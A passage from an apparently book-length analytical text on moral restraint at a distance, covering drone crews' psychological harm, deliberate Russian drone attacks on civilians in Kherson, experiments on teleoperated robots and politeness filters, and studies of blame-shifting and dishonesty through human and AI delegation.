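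If Lee is right, a Reaper crew sees far more of what killing means on screen than a jet pilot sees from the cockpit. A jet pilot typically drops a bomb and flies on, while a Reaper crew may follow a man for days or weeks before a strike and see him play with his children. The sensor operator keeps a laser on him until the missile hits. The crew then keeps the aircraft overhead to check the result, and may see relatives collect the body. After the shift, the crew members drive home to their own families.

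Researchers have found some psychological harm among drone operators, though less than popular accounts of traumatised drone pilots suggest. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed US Air Force drone operators for *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (2014). Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) used medical records to compare drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft.

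| Study | What it measured | Drone crews | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues | Symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, by survey | 4.3% of 1,084 operators | 10% to 18% of military personnel returning from deployment |
| Otto and Webber | Any mental health diagnosis or counselling, from medical records | 8.2% of 709 pilots | 6.0% of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft |

Drone operators appear healthy compared with troops returning from a war zone, many of whom had been shot at, but slightly less healthy than other pilots. After Otto and Webber adjusted for age, earlier mental health problems and other differences, the two groups of pilots no longer differed significantly. Chappelle and colleagues noted that medical records showed post-traumatic stress disorder in fewer than 1% of drone operators, far below the 4.3% in their own study. One possible reason for the gap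 is that aircrew who admit to symptoms can lose permission to fly.

Post-traumatic stress is also a poor measure of guilt, since the diagnosis was developed largely around responses to fear and danger. Some researchers prefer to study moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. A sensor operator who never feared for her life could still suffer from it after seeing a child walk into view seconds before the missile lands. Moral injury isn't an established diagnosis, so nobody has a reliable rate for it among drone crews. Overwork also makes the causes of crews' distress harder to identify. In earlier US Air Force surveys, crews named long hours, changing shifts and too few staff as their main sources of stress.

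For years, France's Reaper crews worked nearer the war, from an air base in Niamey, the capital of Niger, while their aircraft flew over the Sahel. Supporters argued that people who live beside a war are less likely to mistake it for a game. That is plausible, but the ladybug experiment gives little reason to think the shorter distance itself helps much, since a crew in Niamey still watches a screen. Living among other soldiers could matter more, by making the war seem real or by giving crews someone to talk to after a strike. Nobody seems to have compared how crews behave when based near a war and far from it.

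Interviews and clinical surveys can't settle whether drone crews show less restraint, because they measure how people feel after killing rather than what they do beforehand. An operator might fire readily and still suffer for years. Lee's interviewees also chose to talk to him, and anyone who enjoyed the killing had good reason not to volunteer or not to say so. The interviews do show that killing through a screen need not feel like a game, because for some crew members it plainly didn't.

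There is less evidence about how remote crews behave, and it is less reassuring. In February 2010 a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The Los Angeles Times obtained a transcript of the crew's conversation, in which they look eagerly for weapons and play down reports of children. US helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed at least 15 civilians. A US military investigation criticised the crew's reporting as "inaccurate and unprofessional". The crew had watched the vehicles for hours, but the video was grainy and they interpreted it to fit what they expected to see.

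Larry Lewis, an analyst with access to classified US data on strikes in Afghanistan, reported in 2013 that drone strikes there had been about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. Lewis pointed to the drone crews' training, but the crews may also have cared less or had different kinds of targets. The underlying figures are still secret, so outsiders can't check any of these explanations.

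### The drone attacks in Kherson

Russian forces withdrew from the Ukrainian city of Kherson in November 2022 and took up positions across the Dnipro river. From July 2024, their drone operators systematically attacked civilians on the Ukrainian-held side, according to *They are hunting us* (2025), a paper by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine for the UN Human Rights Council. The operators mostly used commercial drones that had been modified to drop explosives and had a camera that showed the target live.

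The victims were people going about their day. In September 2024 a drone followed a 23-year-old woman cycling into the city and dropped an explosive that injured her leg. In January 2025 two drones approached a woman walking her dog and dropped explosives on either side of the bush where she was hiding. Operators also struck buses, taxis and ambulances. In some attacks on cars, they waited until the car had stopped and the passengers were opening the doors.

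The Commission interviewed 91 people from the area and examined more than 300 videos, matching 124 of them to exact locations. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the footage showed that the operators could see their victims well. The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed war crimes, and that the killings were also murder as a crime against humanity because they were part of an organised policy. Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 36 survivors and witnesses, analysed 83 videos, and also concluded that operators with high-resolution pictures had attacked civilians on purpose.

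In a later report to the UN General Assembly, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) found the same kind of attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the front. Local authorities counted over 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured since July 2024. UN monitors attributed 562 civilian casualties in Ukraine in September 2026 to short-range drones, nearly a quarter of the month's total, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026). The figure does not show how many of the attacks were deliberate.

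Russia did not answer 35 written requests from the Commission for access, information and meetings. The Commission also tried to check Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in Russian-held areas, but it couldn't get access and reached no conclusion. These gaps cast little doubt on the main finding, which rests on footage from the drones as well as testimony.

However, the footage is a poor guide to how often operators chose not to attack. It reached the public through Telegram channels that celebrated the strikes, and those channels had no reason to post videos of operators sparing civilians.

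### A clear picture without restraint

The drone attacks in Kherson show that a close picture of the victim is not enough to restore restraint. The operators saw people's clothes, bicycles and dogs, and attacked anyway. They were also just across a river, far closer to their victims than any crew in Nevada. The attacks are evidence against the view that distance or blurred pictures are the main danger.

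A clear picture may still restrain people who have no wish to hurt anyone, such as the participants in the dictator games, but do little to restrain people who set out to kill. There is no comparison group of Russian operators with bad cameras, so nobody knows whether the clear picture made some of them hesitate. One operator, Miroslav Simonov, who served in the elite Russian drone unit Rubikon, cited a strike that injured a civilian woman among his reasons for surrendering, according to Kyiv Post's *‘They Destroyed My Life’*. He also cited abuse and intimidation in his unit. He was speaking to a Ukrainian project that encourages Russians to surrender, so he had reason to say what his hosts wanted to hear.

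A clearer picture makes killing easier for an operator who wants to kill, because an operator with a blurred view can't tell when a car door opens. Good cameras also meant that operators couldn't plausibly claim a mistake, which is why the investigators could be so sure of intent.

Physical presence does not guarantee restraint either. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion that received orders in July 1942 to shoot the Jewish inhabitants of Józefów, in occupied Poland. The commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once, and others dropped out after the shooting started. The rest killed some 1,500 people at point-blank range. Many were sickened by it but took part again the next time.

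Grossman's idea of distance through contempt fits Kherson better than his scale of ranges. The Telegram channels called the operators "hunters" and set attack videos to music in the style of a video game. One posted footage of a burning home with a pig-nose icon. These are familiar forms of moral disengagement, because people blame themselves less for harming someone they have learned to regard as an animal. A doctor at a Kherson hospital made the same comparison as Alston, saying that the soldiers dropped explosives "like it is a video game". The resemblance may have come as much from the music and mockery as from the screen, because British crews also looked at screens and many described something very different.

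### Orders, rewards and impunity

The Commission traced the attacks to units of a single Russian formation, the "Dnepr" Group of Forces, whose commander reports to the head of the Russian General Staff. It found that various units under this command had used the same methods over a long period, and inferred that they were carrying out a policy. Telegram channels linked to the units published maps of a "red zone" in which any vehicle was a target. An operator who attacked a bus there was probably doing what his superiors wanted.

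This makes the attacks poor evidence of what people do when left alone with a drone. They more closely resemble Milgram's experiments with the experimenter in the room. But operators who choose when to strike, and whose comrades publish the results with jokes, don't look like reluctant men under pressure. Without testimony from more operators, it's impossible to say how many acted out of obedience, out of hatred or for fun.

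There is less evidence that rewards played a part. A Ukrainian military spokesman said that some Russian units on another part of the front received 25,000 roubles, about 327 dollars, for each successful drone strike on enemy personnel (Romanenko, *Russian soldiers receive bonuses for FPV drone strikes on Ukrainian troops*, 2026). Ukrainian drone units submit videos of their strikes and earn points and prizes for the Russian soldiers they hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both schemes reward attacks on soldiers, so neither is evidence that anyone paid for attacks on civilians. Applause on a Telegram channel with 50,000 followers may itself have been a reward. Oleksandr Prokudin, the Ukrainian governor of the region, gave another motive, saying that Russia used the area to train new operators (Ukrainska Pravda, *Russia targets Ukrainian civilians in its drone strikes*, 2024). Nobody seems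 to have confirmed this independently.

The evidence of impunity is much stronger. The Commission found no sign that the Russian authorities had tried to stop either the attacks or the videos, although one of the main channels was registered in Russia. The chance of punishment in the inequality was close to zero on the Russian side of the river, regardless of the law.

Recording raises the chance of punishment only when somebody who disapproves can see the footage and reach the operator. It may deter a home-robot worker whose employer checks the recordings. The Kherson operators also recorded everything, but people close to their units published the footage with pride. Where superiors approve of the harm, footage can prove that the operator did as they wished.

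Ukrainian prosecutors can seldom arrest the Russian drone operators they charge. In June 2025 a court convicted a 22-year-old Russian corporal of using a drone to attack two civilians in a village in the region and sentenced him in absentia to 12 years. It was the first such conviction there, IWPR reported. Investigators had struggled to identify the people behind such attacks but have since had more success. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, has named ten suspected operators from one Russian regiment, along with their call signs. In September 2026 prosecutors sent a case against ten Russian servicemen to court over drone attacks on civilians, medics and rescuers, according to UNN's *В суд направили дело против 10 военнослужащих рф за атаки с дронов* (2026). A conviction in absentia has little effect on an operator while he stays in Russia or Russian-held territory, but it could matter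 a great deal if he is captured or travels abroad.

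## Operating a robot body among other people

Unlike a drone pilot, a person who steers a humanoid robot through a shop or a kitchen may spend hours among other people, talking to them and trying not to bump into them. Researchers have only begun to study how these operators treat the people around the robot, mostly in laboratories in Italy and Japan.

### What the operator perceives and controls

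The operator usually sees through the robot's cameras and hears through its microphones. Depending on the equipment, they may move the robot with a joystick, a keyboard or their own arms, which sensors track. Touch is often missing, so an operator who hands a guest a cup of tea may see that the cup is full but not feel that it is too hot to hold.

In *Toward Enhanced Teleoperation Through Embodiment*, Toet, Kuling and colleagues (2020) reviewed how operators come to feel that a machine is part of them. In the classic demonstration, the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter hides a participant's hand, puts a rubber one in view, and strokes both with a brush at the same time. Some people start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs within 6 to 11 seconds. Other experiments have produced similar feelings for unusually long arms and even a tail.

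This feeling is called embodiment. Toet and colleagues break it down into three parts, one of which is the sense of agency.

| Feeling | In plain words | What strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | "This body is mine" | A realistic body, and touch that matches what the person sees |
| Self-location | "I am over there" | Seeing from the artificial body's position, and touch that matches what the person sees |
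| Sense of agency | "I did that" | Movements that match what the person intended |

An operator with a first-person view sees through the robot's eyes, while a third-person view shows the robot from a camera behind or beside it. In virtual reality, people consistently feel ownership of the virtual body only in first person, although a third-person view can still change where they feel they are. Delay weakens both ownership and the sense of agency. The sense of agency also weakens when the machine moves differently from how the person intended.

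A person can have one of these feelings without the other. When an experimenter moved the fake hand, participants lost the sense of agency but still felt that the hand was theirs. An operator may have the opposite experience and know that she knocked over a guest's glass without feeling that the robot's arm was hers.

In *Initial Validation of the Teleoperator-Avatar Robot Interaction Scale (TARX)*, Banks, Harper and Bowman had 141 novices, recruited through university courses, steer a robotic hand and arm by moving their own hand in front of a webcam. The novices sorted silicone balls, signed their names and shook hands with a researcher. On average they rated their sense of control at 5.1 out of 7, but only 17 chose "me" as the best description of the robot. Another 59 saw it as an object, and the rest saw it as a partner or a separate being.

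A headset can make the robot's body feel more like one's own, but this need not change the wearer's social feelings. In *Insights on embodiment induced by visuo-tactile stimulation during robotic telepresence* (Farizon, Dominey and Ventre-Dominey, 2021), 24 participants wore a headset that showed the view from a robot's eyes. The robot faced a mirror, so participants saw a robot where they expected their own reflection. An experimenter stroked the participant's face and the robot's with a paintbrush, either in or out of sync.

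When the strokes were synchronized, participants had stronger feelings of ownership, self-location and agency, but they did not like the robot more or feel closer to it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants did like the robot more when its head moved in time with their own. Farizon and colleagues concluded that embodiment alone is not enough to change social feelings. Both experiments measured only feelings towards the robot, and an operator's feelings towards a person in front of the robot may be different.

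Toet and colleagues expect embodiment to make operators more dexterous, although most of their direct evidence comes from prosthetic hands. If they are right, companies will have a commercial reason to strengthen embodiment, regardless of how it affects operators' morals.

### Lying through a humanoid robot

Embodiment could make an operator more or less honest. Someone who feels at home in the robot's body may keep the inhibitions they have in their own, but they may also enjoy having a second body that nobody connects with them.

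Woźniak, Scattolin and colleagues (2026), in *Non-immersive robot teleoperation does not reliably affect egocentric dishonesty*, compared people acting in person with people acting through iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. Operators steered the robot through an ordinary screen, with either a first-person or a third-person view. Participants did a task in which they could lie to increase their own reward (egocentric dishonesty) or to give a partner more at their own expense (altruistic dishonesty).

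Participants felt strongly in control of the iCub robot and slightly as though its body were their own. Those with the first-person view felt more strongly that they were where the robot was. But neither embodiment nor viewpoint affected selfish lying overall, and people did not reliably cheat more through the robot than in person.

Participants told more generous lies from a first-person viewpoint than from a third-person one. This surprised the researchers. Woźniak writes in *Morality and ethics in interaction with artificial agents* that they had assumed a robot might weaken moral inhibitions. Woźniak suggests that it instead made participants feel closer to their partner, but this explanation came after the result and needs its own test. Woźniak also writes that teleoperation in general made people more generous, but the paper's abstract mentions only a difference between the two viewpoints.

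A generous lie can still do harm. Someone operating a robot cashier might feel close to a customer and ring up a discount the customer isn't entitled to, and the shop would pay for it.

Among participants with the third-person view, those who lied more for their own benefit also reported more of certain odd sensations, such as being outside their body or having more than one body. The sensations may have made lying easier, but a correlation can't establish that, and a researcher who checks many sensations is likely to find a few correlations by chance.

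Related experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Reduced ownership over a virtual body modulates dishonesty* (2022), participants played a card game through a virtual body and could lie to steal money from others. With a third-person view, they felt less ownership of the body, and selfish lying increased. A 2026 conference abstract by Vosa and colleagues, listed by the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT), reports in its title that reducing ownership and agency together decreases dishonesty. The iCub experiment found no overall effect on selfish lying. Any effect of weaker embodiment on lying probably depends heavily on the set-up.

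The iCub experiment is the closest of these to real teleoperation, but the feeling of embodiment was weak, and a headset that produced a stronger one might have a different effect. The participants were also guests in a laboratory, where researchers ran the session and could look at the results. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about M, the moral cost of lying in the inequality G > p × F + M, but very little about what people do when they expect nobody to find out. It also can't show how operators behave seven hours into a shift, after a customer has sworn at them, or when a private letter is lying open on a desk. Lying in a game is only one kind of misconduct, and someone who plays honestly might still use a robot to spy on people.

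### Picking up the robot's opinions

Software can also influence the person who shares control with it. Kubota, Ogawa and colleagues tested this with ERICA, an android that looks like a woman, in *Alignment of the attitude of teleoperators with that of a semi-autonomous android* (2022).

The 45 participants first ranked ten paintings. Each then watched on a monitor as ERICA praised their sixth-ranked painting to a man and persuaded him to buy a postcard of it. The man was in fact one of the experimenters. ERICA's speech was automatic, but one group of 15 held down a button that made her smile while she talked, and another 15 held down a button that made her hand open and close slightly. The remaining 15 pressed a button only to record when she was speaking. Fifteen minutes later, everyone ranked the paintings again.

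| Group | Average change in the painting's rank |
|---|---|
| Controlled the smile | Up 1.3 places |
| Controlled the hand | Up 1.5 places |
| Only watched | Down 0.1 places |

Both groups of operators differed significantly from the watchers, but not from each other. All three groups saw the same movements and pressed a button for the same stretches of time, so hearing ERICA's praise or paying attention to it can't explain the difference. The hand movement added nothing to ERICA's sales talk, but the people who controlled it still came to share her stated preference.

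Kubota and colleagues compare this to role-play, in which people often drift towards the views of the character they are playing. However, the experimenter had asked the operators to cooperate with ERICA, so some may have felt obliged to agree. The groups were also small, and people change their minds more easily about a middling painting than about whether to deceive a customer.

If the effect extends to moral attitudes, how the software treats people would matter for the operator as well as the public. An operator who supplies the smile while a robot pressures pensioners into buying warranties might come to think the warranties are good value. A considerate robot might have the opposite influence. There is little evidence yet for either possibility.

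### What malicious operators could do

Some operators may misbehave on purpose. Shaheen, Brščić and Kanda, at Kyoto University, studied what such people could do with an avatar robot, which lets its operator interact with people in a distant place. For *Investigation of Low-Moral Actions by Malicious Anonymous Operators of Avatar Robots* (2024), they held three workshops, each with four potential future users.

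Few people have used a remotely operated robot, so the participants practised first. Playing an anonymous, malicious operator, they steered a simulated robot through places such as shopping malls and convenience stores, and then a real one. They also played the people such an operator targets. In *Low-Moral Actions by Malicious Anonymous Operators of Avatar Robots*, Shaheen describes a mock art exhibition in which someone in another room drove a robot at a visitor until the visitor had to move.

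The participants then brainstormed what a malicious operator could do using only the robot's movement, cameras and microphones. Their ideas included acts that break social norms but not the law. The researchers sorted the ideas into four categories with 15 subcategories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Violating privacy and security | Eavesdropping, entering forbidden places |
| Inhibiting people | Blocking a hallway, keeping people from something they need |
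| Annoying people | Chasing them, crowding them, misleading them, moving in unnatural ways |
| Destroying or hurting | Injuring someone, damaging property |

The workshops asked twelve people to imagine misconduct, so they don't show how often operators would actually do these things. The results are more useful as a list of behavior to guard against. Many of the items are petty. For example, an operator could upset someone by following them around a shop, even with a robot that has no working arms.

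Petty misconduct is also the hardest to prove. A recording shows that a robot blocked a doorway, but the operator can say that the link froze or that they were trying to turn around. Recordings may therefore do more to deter an operator from photographing a letter than from being a nuisance.

For each of the 15 subcategories, Shaheen and colleagues discuss how to detect the misconduct, limit the damage and prevent it. They took these measures from earlier research on other kinds of robots, and the workshops did not test whether the measures work. Different acts need different defences. For instance, a map of rooms the robot must not enter and a speed limit near people would not stop an operator from listening to a conversation in a room where the robot is allowed to be. Authenticating operators would help with that, because it would show who is at the controls.

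Researchers have also proposed a system that alerts operators when their robot does something they did not intend, according to JST's *Avatar Social Ethics Design* (2023), a progress report from the Japanese agency that funds much of this work. The alert would let a careless operator correct the mistake, and would make it harder for a malicious operator who ignored it to claim afterwards that they hadn't noticed.

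### Why remote workers might be ruder

In a chapter of *Cybernetic Avatars and Society*, Nakano, Kanda and colleagues (2025) predict a "substantial increase in unethical conduct" towards customers when service workers operate robots instead of working in person.

Nakano and colleagues start with what they call "human eyes". A cashier at a counter works in full view of customers and can hardly ignore someone standing a metre away. A cashier operating a robot from home can look away from the screen, and is less afraid to start an argument because the customer can't reach them. Nakano and colleagues compare this to people being nastier online than face to face, for which Suler's factors are one explanation. They expect the worst behaviour from workers who are tired, stressed or upset.

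This is a prediction, and the chapter doesn't measure whether remote workers behave worse in real jobs. The analogy with online hostility is also weak, since Bor and Petersen found that the people most hostile in online politics are similarly hostile offline. Unlike most angry strangers on a forum, a cashier could also lose their wage. Nakano and colleagues accept that much will depend on how anonymous and accountable the workers are. The iCub experiment doesn't settle the question, because it gave participants a chance to cheat but didn't have them deal with rude customers.

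Rude customers may become more common, since the same chapter suggests that people will feel less pressure to be polite to a robot than to a worker standing in front of them. Distance may help the worker bear the abuse, but it might also make justified complaints easier to dismiss.

### Two filters for rude speech

The chapter describes two systems that stop an operator's rudeness from reaching the customer. One is for security guards, who in Japanese shopping malls are expected to stay polite even to people who litter in front of them. This takes practice that a novice working from home doesn't have.

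The guard robot's filter converts the operator's speech to text, and a language model classifies the text by intention, such as greeting a customer or telling someone to stop smoking. The robot then says something polite that serves the same purpose. If the operator snaps "Put that out, you idiot", the robot might say "Excuse me, smoking is not allowed here."

To train the classifier, the researchers collected about 40 utterances for each of nine tasks, half of them suitable for a guard and half rude or in broken language. Then 23 participants operated the robot, with and without the filter, while actors smoked or littered and at first ignored the robot or talked back to it.

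The filter identified the operators' intentions correctly 96% of the time. It also lowered participants' workload scores, which averaged 46 with the filter and 63 without it on a standard scale from 0 to 100. In interviews, participants said they felt less pressure to find polite words on the spot and felt better protected from the public.

However, there was no significant difference in how polite the robot seemed, possibly because the participants were polite enough without help. They were in a study and had worked only briefly, so they had little cause to lose their tempers. If that is the reason, the experiment shows that the filter relieves novices, but not that it restores lost restraint.

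The other system, for a fast-food cashier robot, classifies each utterance as appropriate or inappropriate and estimates how often the operator produces each kind. Operators whose estimated chance of saying something appropriate is above 90% count as "competent" and speak freely. Those whose estimated chance of saying something inappropriate is above 6% count as "subpar", and the robot replaces their words with preset polite ones.

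Twenty-one pairs of participants tested the system in a simulated burger restaurant. In each pair, one person played both a good cashier and a bad one, while the other ordered food. The system classified operators correctly 94% of the time and, when replacing their words, recognised their intentions with 90.6% accuracy. Customers found the bad cashiers more polite and more satisfying to deal with when the system was on, but it made no significant difference to their ratings of the good ones. Of the 21 participants who were asked, 17 preferred the robot with the system.

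These results are better evidence than the guard study's that a filter can improve service. The experiment shows what happens to rude speech, but because the bad cashiers were acting, it doesn't show whether working through a robot makes people rude.

### What the filters cost workers

Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that the filters restrict workers' freedom to speak and give employers more power over them. Employers already give call-centre staff scripts, but staff can depart from a script when there is a good reason, which a filtered operator can't do. If a customer collapses and the operator shouts for a doctor, the robot needs to shout too, but a classifier limited to greetings, orders and thanks may replace the shout with an offer of food. The researchers saw a milder form of this problem, with conversations faltering when operators wanted to say something outside the preset categories.

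Workers may also want to tell customers things their employer would prefer they not hear, such as that the chicken has been out of the fridge since morning. A filter that permits only approved sentences would block that warning as well as insults.

Sorting the operators limits these drawbacks, but some operators will be misclassified. Suppose 50 of a restaurant chain's 1,000 operators are habitually rude, and the system is 94% accurate for rude and polite operators alike. It would correctly restrict 47 of the rude operators but also 6% of the 950 polite ones, or 57 people, so more than half of the restricted operators would be polite. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever rude workers are rare, as the cashier system's designers assume. Operators would need a way to see and challenge their classification, and an emergency button that lets their own voice through.

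### Whether a filter hides misconduct

Hiding a spoken insult from a customer is nearly the same as preventing it, because a customer who never hears it isn't hurt by it. An operator who loses their temper once at the end of a long shift has then done no harm, and it might be kinder to let the moment pass than to discipline them.

An operator who insults customers may also mistreat them in other ways. The Kyoto workshops considered only what someone could do with movement, cameras and microphones, so a speech filter prevents none of the misconduct they listed. An operator who despises a customer could still block her way or film her bag while the robot speaks to her politely. By hiding the insults, the filter also gives her less reason to be suspicious, or to make a complaint that could lead a manager to review the rest of the session.

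Operators might also become ruder once they know the filter keeps their words from reaching the customer. In terms of the inequality, the filter lowers the chance of being caught and may also lower the moral cost, because operators can tell themselves that the customer won't hear. Neither study followed operators long enough to find out.

An employer could avoid some of this by keeping the original words and having someone review repeated abuse. The filter would then make rudeness easier to detect than at an ordinary counter, where a manager hears about it only if a customer complains. But keeping the original words would also mean recording everything a worker mutters at home. The draft guidelines in the chapter by Nakano and colleagues recommend getting operators' consent before using records of their work, but an operator who needs the job may not feel free to refuse.

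The guidelines also recommend telling customers when AI is operating a robot. They don't specify what to tell customers when a human operator decides to speak but software chooses the words. A short notice that software may rephrase what the operator says would at least let customers know that the operator may be angry even when the robot sounds polite.

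## Giving instructions to a person, a robot or an AI agent

A person who gives an instruction doesn't have to carry it out and may never see the result. Before anyone could delegate to an AI agent, economists were studying how this affects generosity by letting people delegate to each other.

### Hiring someone else to be selfish

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments based on the dictator game. Some principals repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing.

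A principal in this position never has to ask for a selfish split, because she can hire an agent who shares very little. Hamman and colleagues argue that she feels less responsible because somebody else chose the amount, and that the agent feels he is only carrying out her wishes. In the inequality, the moral cost M falls for both of them.

### Letting someone else take the blame

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) found that delegating can also protect a selfish person from punishment. In the experiment, run in Zurich with groups of four strangers, player A could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and player B and 1 each for the other two. He could also let B choose, and B stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. Afterwards, one of the other two could pay 1 point to take away up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

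When A chose the unfair split himself, he lost 4.27 points to punishment on average. When he left the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. The punishers knew that A could have guaranteed a fair split, but they still mostly blamed B.

B chose the unfair split 40% of the time, so A's average earnings worked out as follows.

| A's choice | Points before punishment | Lost to punishment | Points left |
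|---|---|---|---|
| Fair split | 5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Unfair split | 9 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Leave it to B | 6.6 (a 40% chance of 9 and a 60% chance of 5) | 0.7 | 5.9 |

Player A therefore earned the most by leaving the decision to B. When somebody could punish them, 56% of A players delegated, compared with 17% when nobody could. In a version with ten rounds, punishers continued to spare A players who delegated, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Delegating in this experiment mainly reduced F, the penalty, whereas in the experiments by Hamman and colleagues it seems to have reduced M.

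In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When the die picked the unfair split, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when he chose it himself. Using the die reduced his punishment by about a third, while delegating to a person reduced it by more than two thirds. An AI agent makes more of a choice than a die does, but many people would think it odd to punish an AI agent.

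*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that people could shift blame onto an intermediary even when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. But in *Shifting blame?* (Garofalo and Rott), when a spokesperson announced a decision someone else had made, recipients of unfair splits punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more. Garofalo and Rott attribute the extra punishment to the way spokespersons delivered the news.

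### Measuring whether people feel they acted

People who give orders may also have a weaker sense of agency than people who act for themselves. Asking them how responsible they feel is an imperfect test, because most people know what a decent person would answer. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People who press the key by choice judge the delay to be shorter than people whose finger moves because a magnetic pulse has stimulated their brain. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

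Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, used this measure with women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, key-presser and victim. The key-presser could earn 0.05 euros each time she gave the victim a painful electric shock. In some rounds she chose freely while the commander watched. In others the commander stood beside her and told her what to do, and both earned the money. The commander and the key-presser each estimated the delay between the keypress and the tone, which averaged 500 milliseconds.

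| Who decided | Key-presser's estimate | Commander's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The key-presser | 437 ms | 475 ms |
| The commander | 487 ms | 477 ms |

Following orders weakened the key-presser's sense of agency, but giving orders did not strengthen the commander's. Commanders' estimates were practically the same whether they gave the orders or only watched. When asked directly, however, they rated their responsibility for their orders at 81.5%, not significantly below the 89% that key-pressers reported when they chose freely. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders knew they ought to feel responsible and answered accordingly.

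Another possibility is that commanders had a weaker sense of agency simply because they spoke instead of moving a finger. In a second experiment, commanders gave their orders by pressing a key and then estimated the delay from their own keypress to the tone. Their estimates were no shorter when the key-presser had to obey than when she could ignore the order. This comparison is less precise because the delay now included the time the key-presser took to react.

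Time estimates also seem to reflect more than the feeling of having caused something. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* (Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues, 2022), participants watched the iCub robot press a key and reported when it had done so. Their judgements shifted in the same way as when they pressed a key themselves, although they had done nothing to make the robot move. The shift was larger in people more inclined to believe that robots have intentions. If people can show signs of agency over a keypress they only watched, a 40-millisecond gap between commanders and key-pressers is weak evidence about how responsible anyone feels.

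A weaker sense of agency didn't consistently lead to more harm. In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave when they pressed the key by choice (31.57 against 29.23 out of 60). In the second, they ordered fewer (31.32 against 36.26). Caspar and colleagues suggest an explanation they had not predicted. Victims in the second experiment couldn't tell whether the commander or the key-presser had decided on a shock, so a key-presser could avoid blame. If so, people may have been responding more to the chance to escape blame than to the difference between ordering and acting.

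### Ordering shocks through a person or a robot

In *Only giving orders?*, only humans pressed the keys. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) added a simple robot that pressed buttons and didn't look like a person. In one of its studies, 48 participants each took a turn giving the orders while watching the victim's hand on a screen. They could order up to 60 shocks in each condition and earned 0.05 euros for each shock.

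| Who decided | Who pressed the button | Shocks out of 60 | How responsible the participant felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | A person | 22.46 | 75.6% |
| The participant | A robot | 22.56 | 86.2% |
| The experimenter, with the participant passing on the order | A person | 27.54 | 55.8% |

Participants ordered nearly the same number of shocks through the robot as through a person. In an earlier study in the same paper, participants ordered an average of 24.13 shocks through the robot and 24.34 through a person. Individuals ordered anywhere from 0 to 60 shocks, so the averages could hide a small difference. Every participant also used both, so some may have ordered similar numbers to be consistent. Still, the results don't support the idea that people order more harm when a machine carries it out.

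Intermediaries passed on an average of 27.54 shocks because most of them did as they were told, as in the variation of Milgram's experiment where another man pressed the switch. The experimenter told them to pass on a shock in 30 of the 60 trials, so someone who simply obeyed would pass on 30. If the experimenter had ordered ten, the average would probably have been close to ten. The figure therefore isn't evidence that intermediaries are crueller. Thirteen of the 48 said they had disobeyed on purpose at least some of the time, ten of them to spare the victim.

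Participants felt more responsible when they commanded a robot to press the button than when they commanded a person. Caspar and colleagues suggest that people can pass some of their responsibility to another human but not to a simple machine, which fits the Zurich finding that people put little blame on the die. Electrical recordings from the scalp also showed a stronger response to the victim's pain, on one of three measures, when participants commanded the robot. In the earlier study, however, participants felt about equally responsible in both cases.

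That earlier study, from 2022, used a brain scanner, and some of its results suggest that people who give orders respond less to a victim's pain than people who deliver the shocks themselves. But none of its participants delivered shocks directly. Caspar and colleagues compared them with people in a separate 2020 study, so differences between the two groups could explain some of the gap. They also left 12 of their 40 recruits out of the brain analysis because those people ordered too few shocks to give a reliable signal, so the scan results leave out the participants who showed the most restraint.

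The robot in these studies pressed whichever button the participant chose, so every participant who wanted a shock had to ask for one explicitly. An AI agent can accept a much vaguer request.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments and finds that vague requests matter a great deal. Most of the experiments used a standard test of honesty. Participants see ten die rolls, report the number after each one, and receive 1 cent for a reported 1, 2 cents for a reported 2, and so on up to 6 cents.

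The ten die rolls that participants saw added up to 35, the average total for a fair die, so honest reporting earned 35 cents. Reporting a 6 every time earned 60 cents, so lying could gain a participant at most 25 cents.

In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". Others chose a set of training examples in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes too high, or always 6. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

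| How participants reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through rules they wrote | About 75% |
| Through training examples they picked | About 50% |
| Through a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

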